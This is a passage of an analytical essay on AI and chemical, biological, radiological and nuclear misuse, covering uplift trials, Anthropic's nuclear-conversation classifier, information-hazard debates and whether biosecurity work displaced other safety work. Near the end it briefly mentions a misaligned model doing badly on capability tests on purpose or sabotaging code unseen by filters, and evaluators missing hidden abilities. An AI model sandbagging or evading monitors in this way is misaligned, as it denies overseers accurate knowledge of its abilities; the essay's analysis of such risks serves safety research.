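Past attacks suggest a different order. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, was interested in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on its weapons programmes. Its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands ill, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

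The cult also tried repeatedly to carry out biological attacks, but these appear to have harmed nobody, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. One member fell into a vat of what should have been a deadly toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning. As for nuclear weapons, the cult bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium.

Much of this comes from interviews with former cult members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, concluded that terrorists would find chemical weapons more accessible than biological ones. According to CNAS, he thought that growing bacteria took hands-on skill, whereas someone with suitable training could make a chemical agent by following a recipe. The cult's chief biologist had trained as a virologist and had little experience with bacteria. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons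 Program* (2001), Rosenau had already taken the cult's failure as a sign that large-scale bioterrorism might be much harder than many people claimed.

The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his away from more effective weapons.

Bleek cautions against generalising from one very odd group. The cult made many mistakes, and a more careful group might avoid some of them.

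Chemical attacks are therefore more likely than biological ones, but biological attacks account for more expected deaths. Righetti's risk model estimates that epidemics started by lone attackers kill about 2,000 people a year in expectation, even without an AI that coaches the attackers. The cult's two sarin attacks killed ten people each on average, so it would take 200 such attacks every year to kill as many. Unlike the sarin deaths, however, the 2,000 figure is an estimate, for a kind of attack that nobody is known to have carried out. If it were 100 times too high, two sarin attacks a year would kill as many people as the epidemics. The case for putting biology first therefore depends heavily on how likely one thinks an unprecedented catastrophe is.

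Sceptics argue against worrying about biology because they doubt that chatbots can replace tacit knowledge, but their argument is also a reason to look harder at chemical weapons. If AI mostly supplies information, it should help most in fields where written instructions are most useful, and on Danzig's account that field is chemistry.

One large trial has compared all four types. Gupta and colleagues, mainly from Amazon, asked 527 people with little relevant training to write attack plans, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only the internet. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The middle two columns describe the plans written with AI.

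| Weapon type | Rated as having expert-level instruction from the model | Estimated chance of mass casualties | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 2.6% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 21% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | Not assessed | No |

Biology came last in both of those columns, and the only material uplift was for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. These results show that a model's ability to help with one kind of weapon is a poor guide to its ability to help with another. They don't refute the case for focusing on biology, because the scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties and so gave no extra weight to a pathogen that might infect millions.

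The nuclear result is little evidence about bombs, because participants planned only how to acquire material and smuggle it across a border. Their budget was $75,000, compared with $7,500 for the other three types. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the chances of mass casualties are expert guesses. After the trial, Amazon strengthened the model's safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

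### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic did work on nuclear risks, but it needed the government's help. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

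The NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could show the other everything. After a year of tests, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs written so that people outside the government could see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It tested the classifier on hundreds of made-up prompts, and the NNSA confirmed that the results matched the correct labels.

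Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (August 2025) reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Anthropic put its overall accuracy at 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, because missing 5.2% of those would produce the 3.8% overall error rate. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance (0.97^80) of flagging none of them. In ordinary use, nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent, so even a small error rate could produce many more false alarms than correct detections.

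The classifier raised some false alarms when events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, flagging people who were only discussing those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. At the time, it was an experimental addition that monitored only part of Claude's traffic.

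### Chemical and nuclear risk in company rules

Six months after announcing the classifier, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks from its scaling policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the company gave no explanation, and suggest that it may have come to think these risks were unlikely to lead to a catastrophe. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of research topics that did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. Its framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities together.

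Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under one threshold, which a model reaches if it would help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe harm. In April 2026 Google added a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe. An attack like the 1995 sarin release on the Tokyo subway might fall under the lower level, though Google gives no examples.

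Legislators in California and Europe kept the traditional grouping of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with their laws, covers all four types, while the framework it designed for itself tracks two.

AI companies have tended to restrict biology more strictly than chemistry, even when their rules name chemical weapons. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) has sections on biological misuse and conventional weapons but none on chemical or nuclear weapons. The report presents selected cases, so the omission does not prove that nobody attempted chemical or nuclear misuse.

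### Who was there to raise the alarm

Biosecurity experts' access to AI safety circles may partly explain why chemical and nuclear risks drew less attention. Biosecurity researchers had shared an institute and a funder with people who worked on AI, while no comparable group of chemists or nuclear weapons specialists had such ties. Open Philanthropy's 2022 technology fellowship, for example, had five biosecurity fellows but no category for chemical or nuclear weapons.

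Secrecy made the difference greater for nuclear weapons. In February 2023 Anthropic could hire consultants to judge a model's answers about biology, but its work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) did not begin until April 2024. Virologists could also write a test, publish the scores and debate them publicly. Nuclear weapons designers cannot do this if the correct answers are classified, so outsiders see fewer results that might alarm them. But secrecy probably reduces the danger too, because a model cannot learn from documents missing from its training data. The lack of public concern about nuclear risk therefore probably reflects this reduced danger as well as the experts' absence.

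Chemistry is a better test of whether the experts' presence mattered, because much of the knowledge is open and the 2022 experiment had already provided a striking demonstration. Chemistry still gained no head start, which suggests that attention did not depend only on evidence. Perhaps the reason was that nobody with a similar position in AI safety took up the cause. However, the absence of chemists may also reflect a judgement about severity. Longtermists looked for threats to humanity's whole future, and a poison is a poor candidate because it harms only the people it reaches. Their concern with such threats was also why they had supported biologists for years. By the time chatbots arrived, this focus on the worst case had helped to determine which experts were close enough to AI companies to warn them.

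Radiological weapons had no comparable worst case, and no influential figure in AI safety pressed for attention to them. Yet they were the only type of weapon for which Gupta and colleagues found material uplift, and a company that tested only for biological risks would have missed it.

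## How information-hazard rules from biology entered AI safety publishing

Unlike nuclear weapons designers, who must keep secrets by law, biologists normally publish their work. They had argued for years about when to withhold findings before AI researchers faced the same choice. Researchers in biology and AI now call this problem an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

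The term "information hazard" came from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who also wrote about AI. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguished several kinds. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, because a skilled person who learns that something is possible may work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points out the most potent of many possibilities that are already public. Bostrom also warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the secret is valuable.

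Redaction can remove a data hazard but does little about an attention hazard. Bostrom's example was a country that talks so much about defending itself against viruses that its enemies decide viruses are worth trying. By that reasoning, everyone who warned legislators about AI and pathogens in 2023 took some risk of encouraging attackers. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that American concern about bioterrorism had already prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological programme. But the leader of Aum Shinrikyo thought similar warnings were a trick, so the effect is hard to predict.

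### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. The teams had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, considered the result important because nobody had known whether the virus could adapt to mammals in this way. The board also feared that the details would let someone else make such a strain.

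In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions and leave out the details. Its advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back. Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals agreed in principle to redact the papers if the US government created a way to share the omitted details.

The board changed its mind in March 2012, after reviewing revised papers and new non-public data and hearing a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12 to 6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They also thought the data might help people who monitor wild viruses, and that redaction could damage cooperation with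 other countries. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse immediately, while the benefits to monitoring would take longer.

The US National Institutes of Health endorsed publication in April. But the Dutch government was using export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting the revised paper, as CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012) reports. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

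The board's members disagreed mainly about whether the data would let somebody make a dangerous virus. Outsiders could not settle this factual question because part of the evidence was secret. Both sides agreed that scientists should consider such risks before starting an experiment, and that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings only with people who had a legitimate need for them.

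Lewis and colleagues, four of the five of whom worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to draw general advice from disputes like this. They recommended predicting hazards before the work begins, asking how much a result would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

The right amount of secrecy therefore depends on who the likely attackers are. Publishing easily found information does little to help a few sophisticated states, which probably know it already or could rediscover it. But it may help many unskilled people complete a step that most of them could not manage alone. AI companies worry mainly about novices, so this reasoning favours withholding even information that an expert would find unremarkable.

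Lewis and colleagues also showed how secrecy can go wrong. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence, which limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their results contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. The danger was smaller than reported, and the secrecy had made the mistake harder to find.

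### What AI researchers already had

AI researchers also had reasons for secrecy that were unrelated to pathogens. On 22 November 2018, ten days after the journal put Lewis and colleagues' paper online, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, announced that it would keep most new results private by default. MIRI explained in *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) that its staff feared insights into making AI safe might also make AI more powerful. They also thought their half-formed ideas were of little use to others, and found that they could think more freely in private.

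OpenAI had already written in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcoming MIRI's decision because other researchers could learn from its consequences.

Three months later, in February 2019, OpenAI began its own experiment. It announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a much smaller version because it feared fake news, impersonation and spam. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) mentions biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with long debates about responsible publication, so OpenAI's staff knew of the biological precedent. Over the following months, OpenAI released larger versions in stages and gave some partners early access. It released the largest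 in November and, in *GPT-2 1.5B release*, described the process as a test case for developers of later models.

The test case was inconclusive. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released by August, which could mean that the delay worked or that it was unnecessary. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, so secrecy could have gained only a few months.

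Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) found in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that most of the arguments about GPT-2 came from computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", the computer security term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics borrowed from the same field when they argued that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

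Shevlane and Dafoe thought the arguments for publishing flaws suited software better than AI. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and automatic updates then deliver the fix to everyone, so publishing the flaw helps defenders. Some viruses, by contrast, have no vaccine however much is known about them. AI that imitates a voice exploits people's habit of trusting voices, which nobody can patch either. They tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than it helped in a significant fraction of AI cases, though they did not weigh the other benefits of openness.

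They also rejected the argument that researchers may as well publish a result because somebody else soon will. If every researcher reasons that way, everything gets published, so they advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Like Lewis and colleagues, they considered what different attackers could do, and expected publication to be most helpful to attackers who could use a result but could not have discovered it. Both worked at the same institute as Lewis and thanked him for comments, so the two fields were in direct contact by then.

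| Practice in AI | What AI researchers already had | What biology added |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a release | Disclosure practice in computer security | The example of a field where there may be no quick repair |
| Keeping research private | MIRI's policy and OpenAI's charter | Little that is visible |
| Withholding test questions | Private test sets, so that models cannot learn the answers in training | A reason to keep the questions from people too |
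| Leaving data out of training | Filtering of offensive or poor text | Judgements about which biological data are dangerous |

The largest addition was indefinite secrecy. A software flaw no longer needs to be hidden once it is patched, and OpenAI had released all of GPT-2 within nine months, but a good question about how to make a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades.

### Withheld questions, arguments and data

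By 2023 Dario Amodei and Clark, who had both signed OpenAI's announcement of the GPT-2 decision, were running Anthropic. When the company reported on its biology tests that July, it called the detailed findings highly sensitive and published only general conclusions. It briefed governments and other laboratories on the details and said it was piloting a "responsible disclosure process", still using a computer-security term for biological findings.

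Secrecy also affected the design of experiments. Gryphon Scientific wrote five tasks for a trial that OpenAI published in January 2024, and based each on a different biological agent to limit what participants might learn. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) includes one sample task but withholds the full list and the marking scheme. For security reasons, participants worked in supervised five-hour sessions and used a version of GPT-4 without browsing or data-analysis tools. OpenAI recruited only 100 people, partly because of information hazards and partly because of cost and time.

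The trial's size left only 25 biologists and 25 students on each side. A comparison of 25 people with 25 others has the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which statisticians consider large. To detect a difference half that size, OpenAI would have needed about 100 people on each side. So caution about information hazards is part of the reason the trial could not show whether GPT-4 gave a modest uplift.

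*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, withheld 122 sensitive biology questions from publication and used them to check the public ones. Two models were tested on both sets, before and after being trained to forget hazardous material, and each scored about the same on the public questions as on the private ones. This is a sensible way to find out whether publishable questions can stand in for secret ones, but the check covered only two models and was not independent.

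The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament restricted arguments as well as facts when they moved their questions about the worst pathogens into separate surveys. As Williams makes clear, they still included engineered pathogens in the main tournament, where teams wrote out their reasoning about one that kills more than 1% of humanity. It is hard to see why they drew the line there, since an argument about how a pathogen might kill 1% of people would probably also interest someone who hoped to kill 10%. A clear drawback of the restriction was that the biological risk experts left no written reasons for rating extinction from an engineered pathogen so much likelier than the superforecasters did.

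Some makers of biological design tools have left dangerous material out of a model's training data, much as a redacted paper leaves out dangerous details. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, excluded viruses that infect people, other animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, a DNA model it released in 2025. Such exclusions are meant to remove the most dangerous details while keeping most of a model's scientific value, but they also make the model less useful to researchers working on vaccines against those viruses.

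In *Generative AI for Biosciences* (2025), Zhang, Chakraborty and colleagues recommend rigorous data filtering as one of several layers of defence but judge existing filtering insufficient. Excluding data from one model's training set does not remove them from public databases, which helps explain why Righetti and colleagues wanted tighter control of the most dangerous datasets.

### What outsiders cannot check

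When a company withholds its evidence, readers have to rely on its reputation. The blogger 1a3orn, for example, had no data with which to check Anthropic's 2023 warnings, and neither sceptics nor Anthropic could show whether the alarm was justified. In 2026, companies assured The New York Times that experts' alarming conversations with chatbots were harmless. Readers could not check that either, because neither the experts nor the newspaper wanted to print the details.

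Secrecy can also make assurances about a model's safety less reliable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an argument by Charnock and colleagues that outside evaluators with limited access to a model are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. A company could then truthfully report that independent testers had found no dangerous ability in a model that has one.

Some of the evidence would be missing even if every company published all it had. Researchers who study whether AI helps people make weapons may break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They therefore often use harmless substitutes, as Active Site did in its laboratory trial. Data on how states use AI are also often classified.

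The best argument for withholding information is that publication is permanent, whereas a company can release a secret later. Lewis and colleagues agreed that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, but added that information clarifying the size of a hazard is very valuable. A well-run test of an AI model provides such information. A marking scheme for a weapons task could teach an attacker something, while a table of average scores would reveal little beyond which model is most capable. The case for hiding scores, sample sizes and failed tests is therefore much weaker than the case for hiding the questions.

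### Ways to check without publishing

The most developed response to this problem is to give vetted reviewers more information than the public gets. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of disclosure. At the lowest, a company answers yes-or-no questions about its internal tests. At a middle level it explains its methods, and at the highest it shares full transcripts, which reviewers could check for mistakes in the testing. The company could redact hazardous passages that do not affect the results, or restrict who sees the riskiest reports.

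This is close to the controlled access the bird flu board asked for in 2012, and it has a similar difficulty, since someone has to decide who qualifies. Reviewers also need permission to publish their conclusions. David Relman tested a chatbot under a confidentiality agreement, so his access did little to help the public judge it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for information hazards can become a cover for selective secrecy. It proposes that a committee approve each restriction, with the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study and an outside expert as members. A public log would record what kind of material the committee withheld and when it would reconsider, and others could appeal. The review date addresses the lack of an end date for secrecy in biology, but outsiders would find it hard to appeal a restriction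 on something they had not seen.

Cryptography can help with narrower questions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting tests, asks researchers to explain what they withhold and lists cryptographic commitments among the possible safeguards. To make such a commitment, researchers would publish a short code computed from the secret questions before running the test. Anyone later given the questions could recompute the code to confirm that they hadn't changed, but the code would not show whether the questions were any good. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, SecureDNA, a system for screening DNA orders, already does something similar by comparing a customer's sequence with a database of hazards without revealing either.

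Published summaries are the easiest reply but also the weakest, because readers can see what a company concluded but cannot repeat the analysis. Rodriguez and colleagues could correct the first account of Active Site's DNA task only because they had the participants' conversations and notebooks.

### Tighter on content, looser on results

Companies and researchers have recently been restricting more dangerous content while disclosing more about their findings. Active Site published detailed results, including its failure to find a large effect. Anthropic described its five misuse cases at some length but did not identify the researchers. Both accounts are more detailed than the few paragraphs of conclusions that Anthropic released in 2023.

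Some test makers avoid the problem by leaving out the most dangerous material. Reflection AI notes that the version of the Virology Capabilities Test released in July 2026 excludes explicitly hazardous material. Developers can therefore report scores with less worry, but the scores measure practical virology, not the ability to make a weapon.

AI companies are becoming more selective about who can use their most capable biological systems. Anthropic wants to reserve its models' most advanced biological abilities for verified users, and the first item in OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* is to equip defenders through "trusted access". Both follow Lewis and colleagues' advice to help good actors more than bad ones, but apply it to tools instead of papers.

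Independent checking has improved less. In August 2026, *Autonomous Research Agents* still described outside checks of AI systems' safety as partial, possible to evade or dependent on access that developers control. The review committees and public logs remain proposals. In 2023, Anthropic called for impartial third parties to test models for national security risks. SecureBio's evaluators now do such work, but they depend on Anthropic for access.

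## Whether the focus on biological misuse displaced other work

Critics have argued that the skilled people who write secret test questions, train filters and draft DNA rules should have been working on other problems. Some researchers who study the harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy, say that policymakers neglected those harms to focus on hypothetical weapons. Some researchers who fear misalignment say that companies should have worked on the harder problem of controlling AI itself instead of on preventing bioweapons.

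### What would count as displacement

The focus on biological misuse displaced other work only if both drew on the same limited supply of money, staff or political attention, and the other work shrank as work on biology grew. A fall in the other work's share of the field does not show that it shrank. For example, if a field grows from 100 researchers, 10 of them on biology, to 200, with 50 on biology, the share working on other topics falls from 90% to 75%, but their number rises from 90 to 150.

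Some of the 40 extra biology researchers might otherwise have worked on something more useful. Finding out would require knowing what they would have done instead, which a head count doesn't measure.

Nobody appears to have published counts of staff, papers or evaluation hours that compare work on biology with work on misalignment and present-day harms over these years. The evidence is a few grants, some search data, one set of survey experiments and the testimony of people involved. Much of it concerns fear of extinction from AI in general, and biological risk is only part of that fear.

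### Bias and privacy

In Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the AI researcher Deborah Raji worried that talk of existential danger would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Raji also expected it to produce bad policy, such as licences for advanced AI that would entrench the few companies able to get them. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that such rules would mainly burden the richest companies and so help smaller ones.

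Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, said that Congress has so little time for technology that people feel "we get one shot". A RAND spokesman answered that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks and AI's other effects at the same time.

RAND's answer is right about analysts, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about legislators, and a Senate committee may have time for only one bill in a week when a think tank can publish two reports. However, biology does not seem to have taken up Congress's one chance to legislate. In April 2025 Congress passed a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including those made with AI, and the bills to require DNA screening were still pending in November 2026.

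Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a second Politico article, that he believed the people who warned him about existential threats were sincere, but that very few of them asked him to regulate biased facial recognition. This is good evidence that the existential-risk side had more lobbyists in his office, but not that civil rights groups lobbied less than before. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Politico that Washington could work on both kinds of risk, but he also called questions about bias in facial recognition a "major distraction", which suggests that he too thought attention was limited.

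A conference has limited time, so giving more of it to one subject leaves less for others. Of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's 2023 AI summit, three dealt with subjects related to catastrophe and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international and national bodies were better placed to deal with present-day harms. By contrast, President Biden's executive order on AI, issued two days before the summit, covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as weapons.

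Present-day harms received less official attention in 2025 while official work on biological misuse continued, which is consistent with displacement. But the Trump administration objected to work on bias and misinformation for unrelated reasons, and would probably have dropped it even if nobody had raised biological risks. The case for displacement is a little stronger in Britain, where ministers presented security as the renamed institute's focus and left bias to other officials, though they denied that its priorities had changed.

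### Surveillance and military targeting

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, made a more specific complaint. They argued that the focus on CBRN weapons had "occluded" discussion of how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and the selection of targets. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Fear of AI-made weapons led policymakers to favour thresholds for computing power and limits on releasing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.
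2. Almost no existing model reached the threshold in Biden's order, so current military uses escaped its reporting rules.
3. Commercial models learn from personal data, which can help an army to watch and target people. An adversary may be able to extract such data from a model's answers without having its weights.
4. The favoured measures therefore do little about a danger that civilians already face.

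The 2024 paper "Mind the Gap" argued that developers should remove personal data from training sets, and that it might be necessary to keep military systems separate from commercial models. The makers of Evo 2, a DNA model, removed dangerous viruses from its training data, but chatbot developers have not treated personal information as a similar hazard.

The claim that concern about CBRN caused the neglect has less support. Khlaaf and colleagues did not compare the amount of work on military AI before and after 2023. Biden's thresholds were also meant to cover models that could carry out cyberattacks or escape control, and governments had a separate motive for exempting military AI from the rules because they were buying it. The paper's main examples of deadly error are Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza, which it acknowledges were not general-purpose models. A rule for commercial chatbots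 would not have covered those systems, whatever risks policymakers were worried about.

### Grants, searches and opinion

The risk of extinction from AI became front-page news in the spring of 2023, which allows a rough comparison of grants made before and after. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are major funders of groups that work on present-day harms, and three of their 2021 grants have counterparts in 2023.

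| Funder and recipient | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years |
| Ford to the Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over 3 years | $1.1 million over 2 years |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over 2 years | $350,000 over 2 years |

The annual amount rose in all three pairs of grants, in the first from $114,000 to about $443,000. That November, ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on present-day harms. Three pairs are a tiny sample, the foundations may have decided on some of the grants before the spring, and there is no comparable series for later years. Still, Ford and MacArthur were not choosing between funding work on bias and work on pathogens. The money for biosecurity came mostly from Open Philanthropy, which had never been a main funder of the groups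 in the table, so it seems doubtful that the two kinds of work were competing for one fixed philanthropic budget.

Google searches changed in a similar way. Interest in algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright rose after that spring. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell, which slightly supports Khlaaf and colleagues' complaint, but the data don't indicate that fear of extinction caused the decline.

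Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), ran the only experiments on the question, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Of their 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, one group read headlines about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

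The headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Participants in every group thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophes. In the second of the three studies, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third, larger study, their rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

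*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, cites Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments showed only that reading five headlines does not make people stop worrying about bias. They did not cover senators' time or laboratories' payrolls, which are more limited than a reader's capacity for worry.

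### The charge from misalignment researchers

In 2025 the head of Anthropic's Safeguards team wrote a post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, to recruit people to build the filters that check every exchange with Claude Opus for dangerous content. A reader replied that most people who could do the job could do something better, such as reducing the risk from misalignment. The reader thought misuse was the smaller danger and closer to being solved. The reader added that filters on Claude do nothing about stolen models or models that anyone can download, and put the downloadable ones 6 to 12 months behind the best. The reader also argued that most of the danger from misuse came from other companies' products, whereas a discovery about misalignment might help all of those companies.

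*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch that year, also calls misuse through companies' own services "relatively unimportant" compared with misalignment and the theft of models. It points out that the plans for misalignment were thin. Anthropic's policy said that once its AI could do all the work of a junior remote researcher, the company would write a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic already had working filters for biology. This difference is consistent with displacement, but also with the company expecting the biological danger to arrive first.

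Whether work on biological misuse competes with other safety work for staff depends on who applies. Anthropic's job advertisement asked for experts in machine learning and said they needed no experience in safety. Hiring an engineer from an advertising firm would add to the number of people working on safety, but hiring an alignment researcher would only move someone from one kind of safety work to another. No company has published figures on where such recruits came from.

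In *Legible vs. illegible AI safety problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, distinguishes problems that company leaders and officials understand from problems they overlook. Leaders will probably hold back an AI while a problem they understand remains unsolved, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for the problems they have overlooked. On this view, work on problems leaders understand has "low or even negative expected value" for anyone worried about extinction, even if it takes no staff from other work.

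Dai's argument was general, but it applies well to biological misuse, which is among the dangers officials understand best. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, it explained that a very broad biology filter let it offer the model to everyone else at once, while waiting for a better filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By the same reasoning, anyone who improved the company's misuse filters after November 2026 would have shortened its pause on releasing new models.

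These delays only postpone release, and a badly misaligned model could do harm inside the company that built it before then. The argument also assumes that leaders do wait, but software companies have long sold products with known faults. If the argument holds, it also counts against work on misalignment once leaders understand misalignment well enough to delay a model over it.

### The opposite advice

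In 2023 some people had the opposite concern, that biological risk was getting too little attention. Entrants in an essay contest that Open Philanthropy held that year took loss of control to be its main concern about AI, and urged it to do more about nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI might make worse. They used forecasts from the website Metaculus to derive a 26% chance of an AI-related catastrophe if people develop human-level AI by 2070. They estimated that 22% of such catastrophes would be unrecoverable ones caused by loss of control, and 23% unrecoverable ones with other causes. If human-level AI is developed by 2070, these figures imply a 5.7% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe from loss of control and a 6.0% chance of one from other causes.

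The two results are nearly equal, but both depend on a long series of single guesses, and a small change to one guess would reverse their order. Equal risks would not justify equal spending anyway. If filters can deal with most misuse cheaply, as the reader of Anthropic's advertisement believed, the next dollar might do more good on misalignment. The essay is better evidence that, in May 2023, people who wanted more work on AI-related pandemics still saw misalignment as the field's favoured subject.

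*AIxBio looks pretty bad*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same complaint more bluntly. Its author suspects that too many people who work on global catastrophes have moved into alignment, leaving very few on the worst biological scenarios. Each side thinks it has lost people to the other. Both could be right that their subject needs more work, but neither has produced the head counts that would show a loss.

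Loss of control returned to public debate in September 2026, and the accord on superintelligence followed in October. Attention to biological misuse rose at the same time, which suggests that it had not crowded out loss of control. Anthropic disclosed its five cases of biological misuse that September, and Panjabi used the accord as an occasion to write about pathogens. Loss of control might still have returned sooner without three years of warnings about bioweapons.

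### Biology as practice

Some people defend misuse work by arguing that it prepares companies to deal with misalignment. Amodei made a version of this argument to senators in 2023, when he suggested starting with more imminent risks. In the discussion of Anthropic's advertisement, another commenter called this the main reason to work on safeguards, and expected both the technical methods and the politics to carry over to misalignment. The team's leader added that competitors copy good safeguards, and recalled being influenced by Anthropic while working at Google DeepMind.

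Some of the practice gained from work on biological misuse should be useful for other risks. Security that stops criminals from stealing a model is a step towards security against states, and a company that has once delayed a product over a test result may find it easier to do so again. Capability tests carry over less well. A virology test is accurate only if the model is trying to answer correctly, and a misaligned model might do badly on purpose. A filter for talk of pathogens would also fail to detect a model sabotaging the code it had been asked to write.

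Work on biological safeguards is useful practice only if companies do it well. The AI Lab Watch post treats these safeguards as the easy test and finds that several companies did poorly on it. For example, Anthropic's security standard did not require protection against many insiders with access to the systems that run its models. The company added this exclusion shortly before it had to meet the standard. If companies struggle to keep a model from criminals, they will probably also struggle to keep a more powerful one from a foreign intelligence service.

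### Other biosecurity work

The most direct testimony of displacement comes from Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University. She told Politico that during a recent stint at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on global catastrophic biological risks, even if that meant ignoring other topics. She said the aim was to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that its work on large-scale threats began long before its first Open Philanthropy grant in 2016, and that it had held only one recent meeting on AI and biotechnology.

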